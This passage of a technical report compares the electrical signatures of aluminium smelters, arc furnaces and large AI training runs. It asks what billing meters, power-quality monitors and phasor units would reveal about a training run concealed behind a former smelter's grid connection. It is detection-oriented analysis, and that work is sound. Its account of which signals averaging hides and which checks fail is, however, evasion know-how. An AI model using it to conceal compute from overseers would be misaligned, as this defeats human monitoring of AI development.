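A six-pulse rectifier produces the 5th, 7th, 11th and 13th harmonics, and a 12-pulse one starts at the 11th. Smelters shift the timing of several 12-pulse units slightly so that their harmonics cancel. ABB describes stations whose units add up to 60 pulses. Ideally, their lowest harmonics are the 59th and 61st, above the 50th, which is the highest that Dominion's monitors log. In practice the units never match exactly, so some lower harmonics remain, and these grow if one unit is out of service.

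A load moves the voltage less where the grid has a higher short-circuit capacity, a measure in MVA of the grid's strength at that point. ABB warns that a single 600 MW potline on a weak grid seriously affects power quality. In one of its examples, total voltage distortion is 44% without a filter and just under 8% with one.

Potline harmonics are predictable. They sit at fixed multiples of the mains frequency and change slowly, because the potline's current is constant.

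### Smelters that vary their load on purpose

Some smelters now earn money by varying their load. In 2008 Alcoa began testing whether its Warrick smelter could provide regulation, the service that balances a grid from minute to minute. The regional grid operator sent a new target every four seconds, and the smelter's control system adjusted the potlines to match. The tests started at 10 MW above or below the normal level, then went to 15 MW. By 2012 the range had reached 25 MW in each direction, a total swing of about 10% of the load, according to *Scoping Study on Industrial Regulation* (Alkadi and Starke, 2012).

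Even under this control, the power does not change very fast. Warrick adjusts its potlines with mechanical tap changers, which switch a transformer between voltages. Each step changes the load by 0.7 to 1.2 MW. Todd and colleagues found that 15 MW of regulation could increase daily tap movements by up to 500%. The grid operator also tended to hold the load in one direction, often down, for up to 30 or 40 minutes. In one test, an entire potline went off during regulation. The plant was following the signal again within ten minutes and fully back on schedule after 35.

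Alcoa's *Dynamic Demand Response* (2015) describes how the Warrick smelter adjusted its load for the grid as a regular business. In 2011 the smelter had a base load of 470 MW and offered 70 MW for continuous control, day and night. It also offered 75 MW that the grid operator could interrupt in an emergency. There were 52 such interruptions in 2010, lasting 41 minutes on average.

Warrick's on-site 732 MW coal-fired power station further complicates the interpretation of meter readings. In 2007 the company recorded over 1,800 responses to market conditions, either by changing its generation or by reducing its load. A meter at the connection to the wider grid would record the difference between generation and load, which could fluctuate while the potlines ran steadily.

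*Flexible electrolysis process for aluminium by TRIMET*, from North Rhine-Westphalia's energy agency, NRW.Energy4Climate, describes 120 converted cells at TRIMET's Essen plant that can take up to 25% (23 MW) more or less power for up to two days. TRIMET fitted heat exchangers to the cells to control how much heat they lose, and changed the conductors so that the varying magnetic field doesn't disturb the liquid metal. The converted line can also shut down completely for 90 minutes. TRIMET's sites had to use such shutdowns 31 times in June 2019.

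Düssel's tests show why the cells need the extra equipment. When operators raised the current from 162 to 180 kA for six hours, an average of about 900 kg of frozen material melted into each cell's bath. The bath then took another four to eight hours to cool. TRIMET calculates that it can hold the heat balance up to about 200 kA by adjusting the anodes and the cooling together, but beyond that the cell overheats. Earlier attempts elsewhere went less well. Wong and colleagues mention trials in Brazil in the 1980s, and cases in which poor heat control let cryolite freeze on the cell bottom and made the cells unstable.

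Warrick and Essen are exceptions. Meier and colleagues rate electrochemical cells in mineral processing as having low flexibility because they often need to run consistently, which is still a fair description of most potlines. When smelters do vary their load, they do it in small steps, ramps and blocks that last from minutes to days. A grid operator has no reason to ask a smelter to raise and lower its load once a second.

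### One heat in an arc furnace

An arc furnace melts scrap with electric arcs, at several thousand degrees, between graphite electrodes and the metal. The common type uses alternating current and has three electrodes, one for each phase of the supply. The furnace works in batches called heats. The figures below are typical values for an illustrative furnace that makes 130 tonnes of steel per heat and draws 100 MW at full power.

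| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Average power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | The roof swings aside and a crane drops in a bucket of scrap | 3 | 0 |
| Bore-in | The electrodes melt their way down into the cold pile | 2 | 60 |
| Melting | Long arcs melt the surrounding scrap | 12 | 100 |
| Second charge | Another bucket fills the space that the melted scrap has left | 3 | 0 |
| Second bore-in | As before, but above a pool of liquid steel | 2 | 60 |
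| Second melting | The rest of the scrap melts | 12 | 100 |
| Refining | Operators adjust the liquid steel's chemistry and temperature | 8 | 65 |
| Tapping | The steel runs out, and workers prepare the furnace for the next heat | 8 | 0 |

The heat takes 50 minutes and uses about 53 MWh, or 405 kWh per tonne. The furnace draws 100 MW while melting but averages 63 MW over the whole heat. It is off for 14 minutes of every heat.

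Operators start at reduced power because the arcs burn near the top of the scrap pile, where they could damage the roof. Once the electrodes have sunk into the scrap, it shields the furnace walls and operators can raise the power. During refining, no scrap is left to shield the walls, so operators use shorter arcs and cover them with foaming slag.

Some mills feed scrap into the furnace on a conveyor instead of from buckets. The arcs then burn above a pool of liquid steel for most of the heat. The power draw is steadier, and it has no gap for a second charge.

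### Why the arcs move reactive power as well

Arc length changes constantly during melting. The scrap under an electrode melts away or slides, the arc jumps from one piece of metal to another, and magnetic forces from the neighbouring arcs push it sideways. Sometimes a pile of scrap collapses against an electrode and causes a short circuit. An arc can also go out, especially in a cold furnace, because cold gas quickly stops conducting. Motors or hydraulics raise and lower the electrodes to correct the length, but an electrode and its arm weigh many tonnes, so the correction takes a large fraction of a second and is too slow to counter faster changes.

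A longer arc has more electrical resistance. To see what that does to the load, treat each arc as a resistance *R*, in series with the reactance *X* of the transformer and cables. Reactance is the opposition to alternating current that produces reactive power, and here it stays fixed. With supply voltage *U*, the three phases together draw

*P* = *U*²*R* / (*R*² + *X*²) and *Q* = *U*²*X* / (*R*² + *X*²).

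Suppose the furnace normally draws 100 MW and 75 Mvar, a power factor of 0.8. If all three arcs change together, the formulas give the following results.

| State of the arcs | Active power (MW) | Reactive power (Mvar) |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0 | 0 |
| Resistance 50% higher | 83 | 42 |
| Normal | 100 | 75 |
| Resistance halved | 96 | 144 |
| Short circuit | 0 | 208 |

When the resistance halves, the active power barely changes, while the reactive power almost doubles. Active power peaks when the resistance *R* equals the reactance *X*. Near that peak, a change in arc length has little effect on active power, because the higher current makes up for the lower resistance. Reactive power keeps rising as the arc shortens, so an instrument that logged only megawatts could miss some of a furnace's biggest disturbances.

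The model leaves out cable resistance, which makes a real short circuit draw some active power. It also treats the arc as a resistor, though a real arc does not behave exactly like one. It still explains why flicker is the main problem furnaces cause for the grid, since swings in reactive power affect the voltage of a high-voltage network particularly strongly.

### A broad spectrum and unequal phases

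An arc furnace's power varies over a continuous range of frequencies, from far below 1 Hz to tens of hertz, because several processes affect the arcs at once. Scrap falls every few seconds or minutes, the electrode controls respond within about a second, and an arc can jump many times a second. The slower variations are generally larger. No single frequency stands out for long, although a badly tuned electrode control can add a broad peak to the spectrum by repeatedly overcorrecting.

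The three arcs also vary separately, which unbalances the phases. If one arc goes out, current can flow only through the other two. In the model above, the furnace's load then falls by exactly half, to 50 MW and 37.5 Mvar, all drawn between two of the three supply conductors. This imbalance disappears as soon as the arc relights, but an arc on another phase may then go out.

Both effects are worst in the first minutes after a bucket goes in, when the scrap is cold, loose and uneven. They fade once a pool of liquid steel forms beneath the electrodes. During refining, the arcs burn onto a flat surface under hot slag, and the power is fairly steady.

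The harmonics in an arc furnace's current also shrink between early melting and refining. The 1992 edition of the IEEE 519 standard puts representative values in early melting at 7.7% of the fundamental for the second harmonic and 5.8% for the third. During refining, the third falls to 2% and the second vanishes. Even-numbered harmonics are a useful sign of an unstable arc because they appear only when the positive and negative halves of the wave differ. A well-balanced rectifier produces almost none. The random changes in the furnace's current also produce interharmonics, which are components at frequencies between whole multiples of the fundamental.

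### Direct-current and ladle furnaces

A direct-current furnace usually has a single graphite electrode above the steel and a return connection in the furnace floor. Thyristors, which are electronic switches, convert the supply to direct current and hold that current nearly constant, as in many potlines. The arc's voltage still changes with its length, so the active power varies irregularly.

Reactive power varies less in a direct-current furnace than in an alternating-current one. Because the direct current is fixed, the current from the grid is nearly fixed too, and so is the apparent power *S*, where *S*² = *P*² + *Q*². If a direct-current furnace normally draws 100 MW and 75 Mvar, *S* is 125 MVA. When the arc's voltage falls by a quarter, the active power drops to 75 MW and the reactive power rises to 100 Mvar. In a short circuit the reactive power reaches about 125 Mvar, compared with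 208 Mvar in an alternating-current furnace with the same normal draw. The single arc also loads all three phases equally, and the furnace's harmonics are mostly those of a rectifier.

After tapping, many mills move the steel to a ladle furnace, which keeps it hot while operators finish adjusting its chemistry. This furnace also uses arcs, but they burn onto liquid steel and are much steadier. It typically draws 10 to 25 MW and switches on and off for minutes at a time. Todd and colleagues list induction and ladle furnaces, which total about 1,000 MW, among the American loads that might be able to provide regulation. They do not list the furnaces that melt the scrap. Mills can still use those furnaces to help the grid in a cruder way, by delaying the next heat, and Meier and colleagues note that demand response programmes already use them.

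### What compensators remove

Utilities rarely accept a furnace without reactive power compensation unless the grid is very strong. The usual remedy is a static var compensator. Its capacitor banks supply a fixed amount of reactive power and filter harmonics, while its thyristor-controlled coils absorb a variable amount of reactive power. When the furnace draws more reactive power, the coils absorb less, so the amount drawn from the grid stays roughly constant.

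If the illustrative furnace's compensator had 150 Mvar of capacitors and coils of the same size, the coils would normally absorb 75 Mvar. If the arcs' resistance halved, the furnace would need 144 Mvar and the coils would absorb only 6. A full short circuit would exceed the compensator's range, and the grid would supply the remaining 58 Mvar. The compensator also evens out much of the imbalance between phases by controlling the coils on each phase separately.

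A thyristor-based compensator takes around 10 milliseconds to respond, because thyristors can change the current only at certain points in the mains cycle, and it typically removes about half of the flicker. A newer type, the STATCOM, builds the required current with faster electronic switches and can remove considerably more.

Neither type of compensator normally stores enough energy to change active power much. If the arcs go out, the load at the connection point falls by 100 MW whatever the compensator does. A mill with good compensation may have steady voltage and nearly equal phases but still show large, irregular swings in megawatts.

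### Is AI training like a steel mill?

People who work on grid reliability often compare AI data centres to steel mills. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) quotes a director at Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, who made the comparison because of the data centres' "very fast, very large ramps". The comparison is accurate for speed. The example site drops by 30 MW once a second, and a furnace in early melting can change by at least that much just as quickly.

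Arc furnaces have been switching around 100 MW on and off for decades. This also undermines Bashir and colleagues' argument that even the largest industrial loads change slowly, and that the grid has never before met a load as big as a smelter that switches as fast as AI training. Potlines, their main example, do change slowly. Training is new partly in its scale, since Bashir and colleagues expect campuses of 2 to 10 GW, and partly in its regularity.

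In the example site, the 1 Hz wave alone accounts for 63% of the variance in power (the average squared distance from the mean), and the rest falls on exact multiples of 1 Hz. If a furnace had the same variance spread evenly between 0 and 5 Hz, a band 0.1 Hz wide around 1 Hz would contain only 2% of it. Real training runs are less regular than the example, and real furnace spectra are not even, so the actual contrast is smaller. It still matters to the grid because a regular load can excite a generator or a long line at that equipment's natural frequency for hours, while a furnace's power swings are irregular and partly cancel.

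The contrast holds only for variations that last seconds. Over an hour, a steel mill has the more regular cycle, because it repeats its heats about 29 times a day, while a training run's average power stays level until it saves a checkpoint or fails. Many steel mills also have a rolling mill behind the same connection, whose motors draw a burst of power each time a piece of steel passes through. These bursts can come at fairly even intervals, usually of many seconds or minutes, so the metered demand can include a regular pattern even when the furnace is irregular.

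The table compares the loads without smoothing equipment, except where it mentions a compensator. The figures in the training column are for the example site.

| | Potline | Alternating-current arc furnace | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level | 95–98% of peak or higher | About 63% of melting power, averaged over a heat | 91% of peak |
| Variation within seconds | Well under 1% | Tens of percent and irregular; worst in early melting | 30%, about once a second |
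| Variation within minutes | About 1%; a few percent in an anode effect; about 10% in total when Warrick regulates | From full power to zero between stages | Steady average, broken by checkpoint dips and failures |
| Variation within days | Flat, apart from outages and demand response | A heat every 40 to 60 minutes, with stops for maintenance | Flat, with occasional stops and restarts |
| Reactive swing | Small and slow | Can exceed the furnace's normal active power; much smaller with a compensator | Usually small, because server power supplies correct their own power factor |
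| Phase balance | Good | Poor in early melting, better in refining | Good |
| Harmonics | Steady, at fixed multiples; mostly cancelled or filtered | Changeable, with even multiples and interharmonics | Mostly low, at fixed multiples |

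## What interval metering shows of each load

A billing meter averages power over intervals of 5 to 60 minutes, each spanning hundreds or thousands of training cycles. A short calculation shows how much of the variation within a cycle can remain in that average.

### What averaging leaves of the training cycle

Suppose that part of a site's power is a smooth wave, *a* sin(2π*ft*), with amplitude *a* and *f* cycles a second. A meter that averages over a window of τ seconds, centred on time *t*, records

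(1/τ) ∫ *a* sin(2π*fs*) d*s* = *a* sin(2π*ft*) × sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ),

where the integral runs from *t* − τ/2 to *t* + τ/2. A sine never exceeds 1, so the factor sin(π*f*τ)/(π*f*τ) never exceeds 1/(π*f*τ) in size, and doubling the window halves this ceiling.

Kimpson and colleagues use the same factor in their simulated meter. For a training run that cycles at 0.9 Hz, they find that even a one-second window, hundreds of times shorter than a billing window, weakens the signal relative to the meter's noise by about two orders of magnitude.

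The example site's wave at 1 Hz has an amplitude of about 15.5 MW. A 15-minute average multiplies this by at most 1/(900π), or 0.00035, which leaves at most 5.5 kW, and a 5-minute average leaves at most 16 kW. If the cycle lasts exactly one second, nothing remains, because both windows hold a whole number of cycles. The sharp edges of the cycle add little, since an incomplete cycle at the end of a window can contribute at most 0.7 seconds at 9 MW above the average, or 7 kW when spread over 15 minutes.

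A good billing meter is accurate to about 0.2%, or roughly 180 kW at this load, which is over 30 times what remains of the wave in a 15-minute reading. Much of that error is constant, though, and cancels when an analyst compares one reading with the next. Ordinary variation between iterations doesn't cancel. If it were as large at the example site as in Ko and Zhu's model, it alone would shift a 15-minute average by about 0.15 MW and a 5-minute average by about 0.25 MW. These shifts are irregular and far larger than what remains of the wave.

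A longer record would not help either. A week contains about 600,000 one-second cycles, and an analyst could recover the pattern from a week of readings only if the cycle's timing drifted by no more than about one cycle in that time. Temperature alone shifts the speed of real training runs by 1–2% over a day.

### Checkpoint dips, anode effects and heats

Checkpoint dips survive averaging much better because no matching rise in load cancels them. Each 30-second dip at the example site removes 0.425 MWh, which lowers a 15-minute reading by 1.7 MW, or 1.9%, and a 5-minute reading by 5.1 MW, or 5.6%. Both reductions are well above the meter's error. A dip that spans two intervals lowers each reading by less.

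Whether the dips form a visible pattern depends on how often the run saves its work. Saving once an hour lowers one 15-minute reading in four. Saving every five minutes lowers every reading equally, so the record is flat at about 86 MW instead of 91 MW. Asynchronous checkpointing, with a half-second pause, would change a reading by less than 30 kW.

A potline's most common disturbance, the anode effect, raises its power draw. An anode effect that adds 4 MW for three minutes raises a 15-minute reading by 0.8 MW. Over several days, a potline's readings should therefore stray mostly upwards, while a training run's should stray mostly downwards. This is weak evidence, because potline power varies by up to about 1% anyway.

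The table compares these effects with the readings that the illustrative arc furnace would produce if it ran its 50-minute heats back to back.

| Interval | Most that the 1 Hz training wave can add | One checkpoint dip | One three-minute anode effect | Lowest and highest furnace readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 16 kW | −5.1 MW | +2.4 MW | 0 and 100 MW |
| 15 min | 5.5 kW | −1.7 MW | +0.8 MW | 17 and 92 MW |
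| 30 min | 2.7 kW | −0.85 MW | +0.4 MW | 48 and 80 MW |
| 60 min | 1.4 kW | −0.43 MW | +0.2 MW | 55 and 68 MW |

The furnace is easy to recognise in 5-minute or 15-minute data but less clear in hourly readings. These still rise and fall by several megawatts, but the pattern repeats every five hours, an alias produced by reading 50-minute heats at 60-minute intervals. Real heats vary in length, so a real mill's hourly record would look uneven instead of cyclic, though still unlike that of a potline or a training run.

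### Two flat lines

A potline and a long training run both appear as almost straight lines at this resolution. Warrick's load factor was at least 98%. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), a study of how data centres could share local grids, gives load factors of 98.7% for a training site and 92.3% for inference. Both of the study's figures are assumptions, because they come from Berkeley Lab's *Shape Maker* (2026), a program that generates hypothetical loads from the baseline, peaks and noise its user chooses.

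Real data centres are usually less steady. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025), written for the consultancy E3, examined telemetry from one large American utility's territory. Only two data centres there had load factors above 90%, and fewer than half were above 80%. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) uses half-hourly data from 87 British data centres, whose load factors stayed above 67%, and profiles from very large Texas sites, where the lowest load factor was 52%.

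A site that grows during the year can have a low load factor even if its daily curve is flat, because its peak at the end of the year is higher than its average for the year. For example, *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) reconstructs the hourly power of 155,410 GPUs in 17 Alibaba clusters over 185 days from records of chip activity. Average demand rose from 46 MW in the first week to 64 MW in the last. The load factor over the whole period was 0.82, yet demand varied by only about 6% within a typical day. These figures are modelled, and they cover a mixture of training, inference and development across several clusters. One site devoted to a single training run could well be flatter.

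Ordinary data centres can be about as flat within the day. UK Power Networks, which runs the local grids in London and the south and east of England, publishes half-hourly profiles of the data centres on its network. Prismatic Labs' *The Cloud Kettle Index* analysed 96 of them and found that the average weekday load varied by at most 5.8%, with nights 3.9% below the midday peak. Averaging hides some of the variation at individual sites, but nothing suggests that most of these company-owned and shared facilities are training large models, so a flat profile is poor evidence of training.

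The reverse mistake, missing training because the load is uneven, is also possible. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* simulated a year at a 10 MW site running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs. The busier the site, the closer its peak load was to its average, because individual jobs starting and stopping had less effect on the total. A half-used research cluster that trains many small models might therefore have a more uneven load than a data centre that trains none.

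UK Power Networks had half-hourly readings for every data centre it identified, but it found the sites through desktop research and outside sources, and only then looked up their meters. In the United States, according to Bessasparis and colleagues, the organisations that balance regional grids don't know that some of the facilities they serve are data centres.

### Slow clues that could separate them

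**Growth.** New data centres take several years to reach full operation, according to Bessasparis and colleagues, who also cite a finding by the Californian utility PG&E that data centres peak at about 67% of their rated load on average. Li's fleet grew in steps as capacity arrived. A smelter that has been running for years doesn't grow this way, but a restarting one does, because operators bring cells back gradually. Each cell adds about 0.7 MW at 4.2 V and 160 kA, and TRIMET's restart took well over a year. Stepped growth therefore helps to tell the two loads apart only if the utility knows that the smelter was already at full production.

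A smelter's potline can stay off for three hours at most, while a data centre can switch off for a day and return to full load within minutes. If a connection's entire load disappears for 12 hours and comes back the same afternoon, it is almost certainly not a potline. One such event would be stronger evidence than months of load factors, but a well-run site might not have one for years. Such a stoppage would also fit a bitcoin mine or a data centre that serves users but does no training.

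Failures and restarts come closest to distinguishing training from other loads. By Meier and colleagues' figures, a failure would cut the example site's load by 27 to 46 MW, and failures could happen tens of times a day. If each restart took five minutes, one failure would lower a 15-minute reading by 9 to 15 MW, several times as much as a checkpoint dip. A potline does not lose a third of its load several times a day unless its owner is selling the flexibility. A site that serves users doesn't either, because the other servers keep running when one fails.

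Frequent, deep and irregular dips suggest a single job that spans most of the site. They do not show that the job is AI training, since a large scientific simulation also stops when one of its machines fails. This evidence also weakens as developers improve their recovery software. If a restart took 30 seconds, the same failure would lower the reading by only 0.9 to 1.5 MW, which is about the size of a checkpoint dip or smaller.

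The metering could also show when a training run begins and ends. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early large language model, took 14.8 days and 1.29 GWh on 10,000 chips, which is a steady load of about 3.6 MW. A site that paused between such jobs would show long flat blocks of load. But idle chips are expensive, so operators have good reason to fill the pauses with other work.

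**Cooling.** Data centres use more power for cooling in hot weather, while a potline has no comparable cooling load. *Reliability-based Sizing of Energy Storage for Large Load Integration* (2026) models data-centre cooling as a base load that follows the outdoor temperature and peaks in summer. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) simulated a facility second by second and found that the power used by cooling and other support equipment varied with the temperature, chiller efficiency and whether the site could cool itself with outside air, rather than staying at a fixed percentage of the computers' power.

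The size of the effect depends on the site's power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is its total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Chen and colleagues put older company data centres at 1.5 to 1.6 and Google's large ones at 1.09. At 1.09, everything except computing takes about 8% of the site's electricity. If a heatwave raised that part by half, the total load would rise by about 4%, compared with about 17% at a PUE of 1.5. Weather therefore affects the total load least at the newest AI sites.

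An afternoon peak alone does not prove that a site has a large cooling load. Li's fleet used the most power at around 17:00 and the least at around 06:00, but the model assumed that cooling and other overheads were a fixed percentage of computing power, so the daily swing must have come from the computing. An analyst would have to compare hot and cool days at the same hour, over a whole summer or longer, to isolate the effect of weather. The result would show that the site cools computers, regardless of what the computers were doing.

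**Power factor.** Many billing meters, including those of UK Power Networks, record reactive as well as active energy. The average power factor is probably of little use, since both kinds of site correct it, but how it changes with load may be more informative. A thyristor rectifier needs extra reactive power when it lowers its voltage, so a potline that turned down its current could show a change that a data centre would not. This can't be tested on the British profiles, because UK Power Networks combined the active and reactive readings into apparent power before publishing them.

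Some large loads shut down when electricity is expensive. Majumder and Aravena (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, studied mining firms in Texas, the largest of which draw up to 700 MW. In the short term, the firms' consumption depended mainly on temperature and electricity prices, not directly on their coins' exchange rates. Warrick and TRIMET also varied their load for money.

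AI developers have less reason to cut their load when prices rise, because idle chips cost them more than they save on electricity. Li estimates that if Alibaba had suspended all its low-priority work at once, the fleet's demand would have fallen by only 3.55 MW, or about 6%. A load that drops sharply whenever prices rise is thus more likely to be a miner or a flexible smelter than a training site. A load that doesn't respond to prices could still be a smelter, since most potlines don't respond either. Price response may also become a weaker clue as grid operators begin to connect data centres on condition that they reduce their load when asked. Li mentions a trial in which a 256-GPU cluster cut its power use by about a quarter for three hours.

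With a year or two of readings, a utility could probably use these clues together to identify a supposed smelter as a data centre. Only the dips after failures help much to distinguish training from other computing. An analyst needs more frequent measurements to make that distinction.

### Hidden cannabis farms and bitcoin mines

Utilities have used consumption data to look for customers who hide how they use electricity. In the largest programme with a public record, SMUD, the utility in Sacramento, California, searched its customers' data for cannabis growers at the request of the police. Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento* says the searches covered all 650,000 customers. Analysts looked for high monthly use and for certain patterns in the hourly readings.

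SMUD passed more than 33,000 tips to the police over a decade, according to EFF, the digital-rights group whose lawyers sued to stop the programme. EFF does not say how many tips led to a cannabis crop, but its account suggests many could not have. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, and one SMUD analyst admitted to using 3,500 kWh at home. Air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could take a customer over the threshold. Sheriff's deputies wrongly accused one man whose consumption was high because of a spinal injury. A court ended the programme, and EFF reads the ruling as barring Californian utilities from giving police a customer's data without evidence that a particular crime occurred.

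The timing of electricity use is a better clue to its purpose than the quantity. Police in Calgary, Canada, suspected Daniel Gomboc of growing cannabis and asked his utility to put a recorder on the line to his house. DWW's *Supreme Court of Canada considers privacy of utility customer data* explains that growers usually run their lamps in 12-hour or 18-hour cycles, which such a recorder shows clearly. After five days, the utility reported that the pattern was consistent with cannabis growing. Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Foiled Again* notes that the search warrant also relied on the smell and on condensation police had seen on the windows.

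Bitcoin mines are recognisable by their steady load because they run day and night. *Electricity Theft Detection from Electricity and Gas Measurements Using Machine Learning* (Alfaverh, Gan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that identified illegal miners by their flat, heavy consumption. The review covers electricity theft of all kinds. The best methods reach 97.7% accuracy on thefts that researchers simulated by altering honest customers' readings. On real cases, the F1 score, which penalises both missed thefts and false accusations, is typically around 85%.

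In Russia, South Ural State University reports 98% accuracy for a smart meter designed to detect cryptocurrency miners with household contracts, according to www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025). A test that wrongly flagged 2% of honest households would still produce about 13,000 false alarms if a utility with as many customers as Sacramento's used it on all of them. Utilities still depend on inspections. CryptoNewz's *Power Thefts from Illegal Crypto Mining Jumped 300% in 6 Years*, a trade-press item, reports that the Malaysian utility TNB compiled its figures on mining thefts through joint operations with police, local councils and other agencies.

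All of these searches were easier than finding AI training behind a smelter's connection. The Russian miners draw up to 200 kW on household contracts, which comes to about 144,000 kWh over a month of continuous running, some 50 times Sacramento's final threshold. A data centre in an old smelter may draw no more than the smelter did. Utilities can compare a suspicious house with thousands of ordinary ones, but few utilities serve more than one or two smelters. Cannabis lamps switch on and off over hours, slowly enough for any interval meter to record. A miner's flat load stands out among households because people sleep and go to work, but a potline's load is supposed to be flat. Police with a warrant can enter a house to check, whereas the utility's staff may not enter the data centre at Hawesville.

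## What power-quality monitors and phasor units show of each load

Power-quality monitors and phasor measurement units both measure fast enough to follow a one-second training cycle. Whether the cycle appears in the utility's files depends on how often the instrument saves a reading and which quantity it saves.

### Fast readings and stored summaries

The shortest standard reading in a power-quality monitor covers about 200 milliseconds, a fifth of the training cycle, and keeps about 94% of a smooth 1 Hz swing. It keeps 76% of the example site's 2 Hz component and half of the 3 Hz one, which slightly rounds the edges of the cycle. In each second of the record, at least one reading would be 100 MW, and the lowest would be between 70 and 77.5 MW, depending on where the windows fell.

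Averaging over longer windows removes most or all of the cycle. At the example site, the 3-second value spans three whole cycles, so it stays at 91 MW. If each cycle lasted 1.1 seconds, about 9% of the swing would remain. A 10-minute value retains at most 8 kW of the 1 Hz wave. Training runs with longer cycles leave more of the swing in the 3-second values, but the readings can show the wrong period. A five-second cycle would keep half its size, but readings three seconds apart are too sparse to track it, so it would appear as a 7.5-second cycle.

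A monitor usually saves its fast values only when the voltage dips below 90% of normal, and a training cycle doesn't lower the voltage nearly that far. A utility's monitor could therefore measure the cycle all day and keep no record of it.

Many monitors can save the highest and lowest short readings in each 10-minute interval as well as the average, which would preserve part of the evidence. For active power at the example site, the high and low would be 100 MW and about 70 MW in most intervals, with the low occasionally falling to 40 MW when the run saved a checkpoint. A potline's two values would usually be within a few percent of each other, and an arc furnace's might be 0 and just over 100 MW. However, the extremes do not show how often the power changed, so they could not distinguish a training cycle from a large motor that starts every few minutes.

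### Why voltage hides a training run

A monitor set up only to check the supply may record little besides voltage, which is a poor guide to training. When a load's active power rises by Δ*P* and its reactive power by Δ*Q*, the voltage *V* at the connection point falls by roughly

Δ*V*/*V* ≈ (*R*Δ*P* + *X*Δ*Q*) / *V*²,

where *R* and *X* are the resistance and reactance of the grid that feeds the site. High-voltage lines have much more reactance than resistance, so reactive power has the larger effect.

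Suppose the short-circuit capacity is 5,000 MVA and *X* is ten times *R*. A 30 MW swing in active power then moves the voltage by about 0.06%, while a 30 Mvar swing in reactive power moves it by about 0.6%. On a grid one fifth as strong, both changes would be five times as large.

Active power mainly shifts the timing of the voltage wave. The change in its angle, in radians, is roughly

Δ*θ* ≈ (*X*Δ*P* − *R*Δ*Q*) / *V*²,

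which comes to 0.34 degrees for a 30 MW swing. The table applies both formulas to the example site, the 101 MW potline and the illustrative furnace without a compensator, all on the same 5,000 MVA grid.

| Change in the load | Active power | Reactive power | Voltage | Size of angle change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site stops computing and starts communicating | −30 MW | None | +0.06% | 0.34° |
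| One potline cell has an anode effect | +4 MW | None | −0.01% | 0.05° |
| Resistance of the furnace's arcs halves | −4 MW | +69 Mvar | −1.4% | 0.12° |
| All the furnace's arcs go out | −100 MW | −75 Mvar | +1.7% | 1.1° |
| The furnace's electrodes short-circuit | −100 MW | +133 Mvar | −2.5% | 1.3° |

Halving the arcs' resistance moves the voltage more than 20 times as far as a training cycle does, but moves the angle only about a third as far. Recording both quantities could therefore help tell the two loads apart.

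The 0.06% figure assumes that the training site's reactive power stays constant. If the site instead held its power factor at 0.98, its reactive power would fall by 6 Mvar each time its active power fell by 30 MW, and the voltage would change by about 0.18%, which is three times as much but still small. The size of the change depends on how the operator has set up the site's power supplies.

Current measurements show the full swing of the training cycle. On a 161 kV connection with a power factor close to 1, the example site would draw about 359 amperes while computing and 251 while communicating. Active power shows the same 30% drop, and measuring it also lets the utility distinguish a change in the site's consumption from a change in its reactive power, which it cannot do from current alone.

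The voltage angle is useful where the utility has no access to the site's current. A 0.34-degree change is about 16 times the error from a one-microsecond clock fault. But the angle is meaningful only relative to the angle at another phasor unit elsewhere on the grid. Other customers and generators also change it, so an analyst would have to pick out the part that repeats.

If a compensator perfectly cancelled the furnace's reactive swings, losing all three arcs would change the voltage by about 0.2% instead of 1.7%. Active power would then be the better guide to a furnace too.

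### How a flickermeter scores a one-second cycle

The flicker index, Pst, rates voltage changes by how much they would annoy a person under an incandescent lamp. A flickermeter calculates it in five steps:

1. It scales the incoming voltage to a fixed reference level.
2. It squares the voltage to extract the slow variation in its size.
3. It filters that variation and weights each frequency by how strongly a lamp and the human eye respond to it.
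4. It squares and smooths the result to imitate the brain's reaction, which gives a running level of visible flicker.
5. It ranks those levels over 10 minutes and combines them into one number.

The last step uses the formula

Pst = √(0.0314 *P*₀.₁ + 0.0525 *P*₁ + 0.0657 *P*₃ + 0.28 *P*₁₀ + 0.08 *P*₅₀),

where *P*₁₀, for example, is the level that the flicker exceeded for 10% of the time. At a Pst of 1, about half of observers find the flicker irritating. Doubling the size of every voltage change doubles the index.

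The eye is most sensitive to flicker at about 8.8 Hz. With a 230-volt lamp, a smooth voltage swing of 0.25% is just visible at that frequency, compared with about 1.4% at 1 Hz. A training cycle has a somewhat higher Pst than a smooth wave because its sharp edges contain faster components. But a square pattern that repeats about once a second still needs voltage steps of roughly 0.84% to reach a Pst of 1 with a 120-volt lamp. The example site's steps of 0.06% would give a Pst of about 0.07, which flicker from other customers would normally hide.

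Engineers usually estimate a furnace's flicker with a rule of thumb:

Pst ≈ *K* × *S*f / *S*g.

Here *S*f is the power in MVA that the furnace draws when its electrodes short-circuit, *S*g is the grid's short-circuit capacity, and *K* is an empirical factor, usually between 48 and 85 for alternating-current furnaces. The result is the level that Pst should exceed only 1% of the time. For the illustrative furnace, *S*f is 208 MVA, so on the 5,000 MVA grid the rule gives 2.0 to 3.5. A compensator that removed half the flicker would lower this to between 1.0 and 1.8, still above 0.8, a common planning limit for high-voltage grids, so the furnace would need a better compensator or a stronger connection.

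The rule does not apply to data centres, because *K* reflects the random reactive swings of melting scrap. A high Pst at a supposed data centre would be a reason to look for another cause. A low Pst does little to identify the load, since potlines, data centres and well-compensated furnaces can all produce one.

### A simulation of data-centre flicker

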